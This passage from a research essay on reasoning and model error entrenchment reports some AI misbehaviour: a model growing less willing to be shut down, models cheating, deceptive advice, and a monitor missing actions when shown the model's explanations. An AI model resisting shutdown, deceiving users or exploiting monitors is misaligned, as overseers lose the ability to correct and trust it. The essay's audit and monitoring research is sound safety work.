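Rates above 50% should rise and rates below 50% should fall. With k = 2, Claude Sonnet 4's willingness to be turned off should have risen from 60% to 69%, but it fell to 47%. GPT-4o's rate of yielding to moral authorities should have fallen from about 10% to about 1%, but it rose to 32%. When the pressure was misleading, only three of the nine models in the table on moral pressure moved in the predicted direction.

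*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) provides another counterexample, in which the content of the reasoning mattered more than the amount. It tests whether models put protecting a particular subject ahead of weighing the physical consequences of two actions. Inserting reasoning that favoured protection made models more likely to put protection first. Raising the effort setting made several models less likely to do so, but the effect was not uniform across all models.

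To test the argument, researchers need to know a model's disposition before it reasons. Otherwise, a defender could explain any result by inferring the disposition from what the model did after reasoning. For example, a defender could say that GPT-4o was always disposed to defer to authority, and that reasoning only revealed what its direct answers didn't show. Researchers could avoid this problem by training copies of one model to lean in opposite directions, then varying the reasoning effort. If more reasoning moved both copies the same way, or reliably corrected the bad lean without new information, the argument would be wrong. The experiment by Wilhelm and colleagues comes closest to this test, but it didn't include an opposite lean or compare the rate of actual cheating at different reasoning lengths.

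The evidence better fits the narrower claim that reasoning makes a model safer when it adds a rule or fact missing from the immediate answer, and less safe when it adds a bad consideration. GPT-OSS, for example, became safer when its reasoning identified the purpose of scattered instructions. Bad considerations include unsupported expert opinions and a grader's preferences. Both training and the prompt affect which kind a model adds.

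### How much a second look is worth

If a model still approves an action after long thought, that is weak evidence that the action is safe. What matters is how often the model would also approve an unsafe one:

odds after approval = odds before × P(approve | safe) / P(approve | unsafe)

Suppose nine in ten proposed actions are safe, and a model approves all the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones. Its approval raises the probability that an action is safe from 90% to about 94%, or from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 15 to 1. The table shows the value of different second checks, assuming each passes every safe action. The shares in the middle column are illustrative.

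| Second check | Unsafe actions it passes, among those already approved | Chance that an action passing both checks is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The same model thinks for longer | 95% | 94.0% |
| A different model | 60% | 96.2% |
| Evidence from outside the model | 10% | 99.3% |

Longer thinking barely helps here because the model repeats nearly all its mistakes. It would help more on requests like those Fu and colleagues used, where extra effort uncovered hidden harm. Even then, a developer can learn more from a refusal after long thought than from an approval, provided the model doesn't also refuse many harmless requests.

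Using a different model as the reviewer helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, so choosing a reviewer from another developer doesn't guarantee independence. The reviewer should probably also judge the action before reading the first model's reasoning. In Anthropic's incident assessment, a monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's explanations.

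Outside evidence can settle questions that reasoning can't. An agent unsure whether a server is simulated or belongs to a real company can check who owns it or ask the operator, but a longer argument that it is simulated won't change whether it is. Outside evidence helps less with moral questions, where there may be nothing comparable to look up.

A human reviewer can supply a missing fact or decide what the user actually wants. But reviewers who rely on the reasoning trace could miss the same problems as the model. Yuan and colleagues removed any part of the traces that revealed the decision, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the model's advice from the rest. It identified 97% of the traces that led to honest advice but only 53% of those that led to deceptive advice. Half the traces were of each kind, so about a third of those it judged honest led to deception. Human readers might do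 better, but many traces read like balanced accounts of both options, which could easily reassure a reviewer. It's safer for reviewers to examine the proposed action and the evidence for it before the agent takes a step that it can't undo.

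## How to test a model for entrenchment

A developer can measure how often reasoning entrenches a model's errors, which affects how far the developer can trust the model to check its own answers. The test requires questions with known answers, a model that can run with and without reasoning, and at least one model from another family. Althoubi's experiment with Qwen3 covered several of the steps below. The other steps address explanations that the experiment left open.

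### Collecting the answers

The tester first runs the same model with reasoning on and off, keeping the prompt and sampling settings the same. Using the same weights rules out differences in size, training data and model family. The tester also needs to check that the switch works. Althoubi reports that when Bahuguna tried to turn thinking on and off in a commercially hosted model, the provider accepted the setting but ignored it. Some models can't stop reasoning at all. When Kraishan asked DeepSeek-R1 for zero reasoning tokens, it produced 1,188 on average.

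Next, the tester logs how many reasoning tokens each answer used, because the token limit doesn't reliably control how much a model reasons. In Kraishan's study, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded a 1,024-token limit. Raising the limit didn't lengthen GPT-5.1's reasoning, because the service that relayed the requests converted token limits into an effort level.

The tester should also log which responses ran out of tokens before giving an answer. In a small trial by Bahuguna, Qwen3.5-9B answered only 59% of requests even with a limit of 8,192 tokens. If most of the unfinished responses come from hard questions, dropping them will make the model look more accurate than it is.

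Each question needs many samples in each mode, because one wrong answer could be a random error. If a model gives a particular answer 60% of the time, the standard error of an estimate of that rate is 17 percentage points with eight samples and 9 with 32. Even eight samples in each mode for all 198 GPQA Diamond questions would take Qwen3-8B about 18 million tokens, since it used about 9,500 tokens per answer with reasoning and 1,900 without in Althoubi's tests. It also helps to use half the samples to choose questions for closer study and the other half to measure them. Otherwise, some questions will be chosen only because the model's errors on them happened to agree.

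The tester then shuffles the answer options, or rewords the question if there are no options, and samples again. Shuffling helps the tester distinguish whether the model prefers an answer or its position. Ding did this with 48 GPQA Diamond questions, with the options in their original order and two random ones. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, although it was correct as often as any other option. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, but with so few questions the confidence intervals overlapped.

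Many errors persist when a question is reworded. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* found, according to Bahuguna's summary, that 60% of the errors GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made on financial questions were at least 80% consistent across rewordings.

### Comparing the wrong answers

The tester keeps only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning on and at least twice with it off. The tester then checks whether the average collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, is higher with reasoning on. Using the same questions for both modes keeps the average from rising merely because reasoning helped the model answer the easier ones correctly.

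The index also rises when reasoning only corrects other, scattered mistakes, so the tester measures how often the leading mistake occurs among all samples, right and wrong. Only a rise in that share shows that reasoning has made the mistake more likely.

A test for entrenchment must also check how often the model makes the same mistake without reasoning. If the mistake was already its most common answer, reasoning strengthened an existing preference. If the mistake was rare or absent, reasoning introduced it, which calls for a different remedy. In that case, prefix truncation, which makes the model answer partway through its trace, can show where the model switched to the wrong answer.

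Finally, the tester gives the same questions to models from other families and sets aside the mistakes they share, since those aren't particular to this model. Some models will choose the same wrong answer by chance, so the tester needs to estimate how often that would happen. Ding found 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which was not statistically significant.

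In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Bahuguna also reports that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made consistent errors on the same questions 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

*Too Consistent to Detect* seems to show the opposite. Llama 3.1 70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made the same error in every sample. But that figure includes questions that Llama, the larger model, got right, while Ding counted only questions that both models missed. A tester should report how often the other model also fails and, when it does, how often it gives the same wrong answer.

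### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester gives a model several hundred four-option questions and finds 40 matched questions on which at least 80% of its wrong answers agree when reasoning is on. When the tester shuffles the options, the agreement disappears on 12 of these questions, leaving 28. The model was probably choosing by position on those 12.

The tester sorts these 28 by whether the mistake was already the model's leading answer without reasoning, and by whether a model from a second family favours the same mistake:

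| | Second family favours the same mistake | Second family does not |
|---|---|---|
| Already the leading answer without reasoning | 11 | 8 |
| Not the leading answer without reasoning | 4 | 5 |

Removing the 15 shared mistakes leaves 13 that are specific to the model. Reasoning introduced five of these, and the model already favoured the other eight. Three of those eight are no more common among all samples than before, so reasoning only removed other errors. The other five have become more common, and only these meet every part of the definition of entrenchment. A tester who looked only at agreement among wrong answers would have reported entrenchment on 40 questions.

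The estimate is rough, partly because some of the 15 shared mistakes will be coincidences. Suppose the second model gets 24 of the 28 questions wrong. If s of those mistakes have a common cause, and the two models match on a third of the others by chance, then

s + (24 − s)/3 = 15

which gives s = 10.5. The tester has probably removed four or five questions that belonged in the model-specific group. A third family would help to identify them. Sampling error matters more. Five out of 40 is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 26%, so this audit could show that the model entrenches some errors but couldn't give a precise rate.

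### Why ordinary warning signs miss these errors

Developers would like to spot an entrenched error without an answer key or a full audit. The usual approach is to give each answer a doubt score, ideally higher for wrong answers. Researchers measure how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

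*Too Consistent to Detect* tested error-detection methods on errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. One method, semantic entropy, measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but 0.46 for repeated errors, slightly worse than guessing.

Much of that gap follows from how the researchers selected the errors. Repeated errors barely vary, so semantic entropy can at best rate them as doubtful as right answers, and any right answer that varies more will look more doubtful. Methods that don't rely on repeated samples give more informative results. The model's own token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 on varying errors and 0.63 on repeated ones. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, scored 0.92 and 0.79. So repeated errors also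 look more like right answers inside the model than varying errors do.

Agreement between samples is a weak guide to whether an answer is right, even without selecting for repeated errors. Across 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, Ding found rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's samples agreed more than GPT-4.1 mini's (89% against 82%), but its majority answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). Agreement was still useful for saving money, since stopping once enough samples agreed cut the number of samples by 60% in a simulation without increasing errors.

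Agreement did better in Althoubi's mathematics tests, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off. On GPQA Diamond, the AUROC was about 0.74 in both modes. Mathematics questions allow many wrong answers, so agreement on the same wrong answer is less likely to happen by chance, and the model also got far fewer of these questions wrong. A developer who validates agreement on mathematics could easily trust it too much on multiple-choice science.

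Token probabilities have other weaknesses. Bahuguna averaged a model's uncertainty over whole responses of about 600 tokens and found that leaving out the answer token barely changed the result. The average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was. At the answer token, the model was nearly always certain. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median odds in favour of the chosen letter were at least 780 million to one.

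Across all questions, these probabilities differed slightly between right and wrong answers, with 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones passing a high threshold of certainty. But when the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, Bahuguna detected no difference in their probabilities. The probabilities could therefore help a little in deciding which questions to doubt, but probably not in a vote, which chooses between answers to the same question. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, had no reasoning training.

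Althoubi tested whether giving more weight to more confident samples improves voting. None of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Without correction, five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the cases where they differed, so any benefit is too small to matter much.

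Switching on reasoning can change how a confidence signal relates to correctness. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so with reasoning on, a more probable answer counted as less likely to be right. For the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes. Each weight describes one signal's effect with the other five held constant, and comes from a single fit with no margin of error. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that high probability on its own predicts a wrong answer, but it is a good reason to recalibrate a warning system after changing the reasoning setting.

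### Asking a second model

A second model that doesn't share the first model's error may help detect it. *Too Consistent to Detect* used this idea to improve its probe. A second model read the first model's answer, a separate probe examined the second model's internal activity, and the method combined the two probes' scores. On Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors, this raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on general trivia and tested on science, AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

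Adding a second model improved the score even when it was smaller than the first, though a larger one helped more. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one instead raised it to 0.879. The second model only has to process the answer, which takes little compute, but the method requires labelled answers for training and access to both models' internal activity.

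Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, removed the need for training. Their method measures how surprising the second model finds the first model's answer:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, and p is the probability that the second model gives to each. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gave that year a low probability, which marked the answer as a likely error. (The right year is 1941.)

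On MMLU, surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Models of similar size from different families worked as well as much larger ones. On grade-school mathematics, surprise scored only 0.62. Having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers scored 0.90 there, but it took far more computation because the second model had to write out a solution.

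The method fails when the two models have the same knowledge gaps. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions, AUROC fell to 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the answers came from long reasoning traces. Today's more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so a second model may catch fewer of them.

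### Rewriting the end of a trace

Another method needs only one model. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, kept the first three-quarters of a reasoning trace, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether the same answer came back. They tested five open reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems. Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test, though the difference varied a lot:

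| Model and test | Right answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back | Accuracy needed for the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience | 66.0% | 22.3% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 39% |
| Ministral 3 14B, AIME 2025 | 77.3% | 26.1% | 25% |
| Nemotron 2 9B, FrontierScience | 45.0% | 37.5% | 45% |

The last column shows what a vote can gain by giving more weight to answers that come back. If a question has only two possible answers, a plain vote over many samples succeeds when the model is right more than half the time. Iwase and colleagues prove that the weighted vote succeeds when the model's accuracy exceeds

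r_W / (r_C + r_W)

where r_C and r_W are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. The column applies this formula to the average rates, so it is only a rough guide to any single question.

This signal, called prefix consistency, distinguished right samples from wrong ones better than the alternatives did in 15 of the 20 combinations. The weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and 21 times fewer in the best case, to get 99% of the improvement that plain voting can give over a single answer. The reduction is smaller for lower targets. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, the weighted vote used about 95% fewer tokens at the 99% target but only about a third fewer at the 75% target.

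These comparisons include the extra text from rewriting, which makes each sample roughly a quarter longer. The method also requires a visible trace that the model can continue from the middle, and many commercial services don't offer one.

Prefix consistency is less useful for finding entrenched errors. The AUROC results exclude every question on which all the samples were wrong, where entrenchment is likely to be strongest. The model would also tend to repeat an entrenched answer when it continues from the truncated trace, and the method would count that as a sign of reliability. In an audit with an answer key, though, the rate at which a wrong answer recurs directly measures how firmly the first part of the trace has committed the model to it.

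### Traps in reading the results

Question difficulty can make a useless signal look informative, because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. In Althoubi's tests, the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" seemed to predict Qwen3-8B's errors on MATH-500 well, with an AUROC of 0.81. Adjusting for response length lowered the AUROC to 0.47, no better than chance. Anyone who finds a promising sign of entrenchment in a trace's text should first check that it predicts errors better than trace length alone.

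Unequal headroom distorts comparisons of warning signs as well as of voting gains. On a multiple-choice test, AUROC has a limit below 1, because no signal from the model can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If a model has accuracy a and random guessing is right with probability c, the share of questions it really knows is about

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

and the highest AUROC that any such signal can reach is

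(K + (1 − K)c/2) / a

Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of its usable GPQA Diamond answers, where guessing gives 25%. This implies that it got about 18% right without guessing, which limits AUROC to 0.735 because lucky guesses can't be distinguished from wrong ones. Much of the gap between agreement's AUROC of 0.605 and a perfect score of 1 came from lucky guesses.

Comparing model families should remove most questions with faulty answer keys, since other good models will also reject the official answer. In Ding's comparison, all four models got the same six of 46 questions wrong, and on one of these every model chose D when the official answer was B. But if the tested model is much stronger than the others, it may be the only one to find the right answer, and the audit will count its correct answer as a model-specific error. An expert should therefore check the few questions that remain.

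### Testing where no answer is right

On questions of taste, risk or morality, a tester can't compare wrong answers, but much of the procedure still works. The tester can keep the weights fixed, log tokens, sample repeatedly and then change one irrelevant detail, as Kraishan did with anchors and frames. A third version of the question, with only a harmless rewording, shows how much the answers shift when just the wording changes.

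The number of scenarios limits what such a test can show, however many samples the tester takes from each one. With five scenarios per bias, as in Kraishan's study, a two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each shift, gives p = 0.0625 even if all five shift the same way. Six out of six would give p = 0.031. Writing more scenarios is therefore better than drawing more samples from each.

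A tester can also check whether reasoning strengthens a model's initial preference. The tester samples answers without reasoning, uses half of them to identify the answer the model favours, and uses the other half to measure how often the model gives that answer. If the model gives it in 65% of that second half and in 90% of the samples with reasoning, reasoning has strengthened the preference. When the model states probabilities, the Martingale Score measures a similar tendency along a single trace. Testing other model families can show whether the preference is particular to this model.

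For forecasts, the tester can record the probabilities the model gives with and without reasoning. Once the outcomes are known, the tester can check whether the probabilities closer to 0% or 100% were also more accurate.
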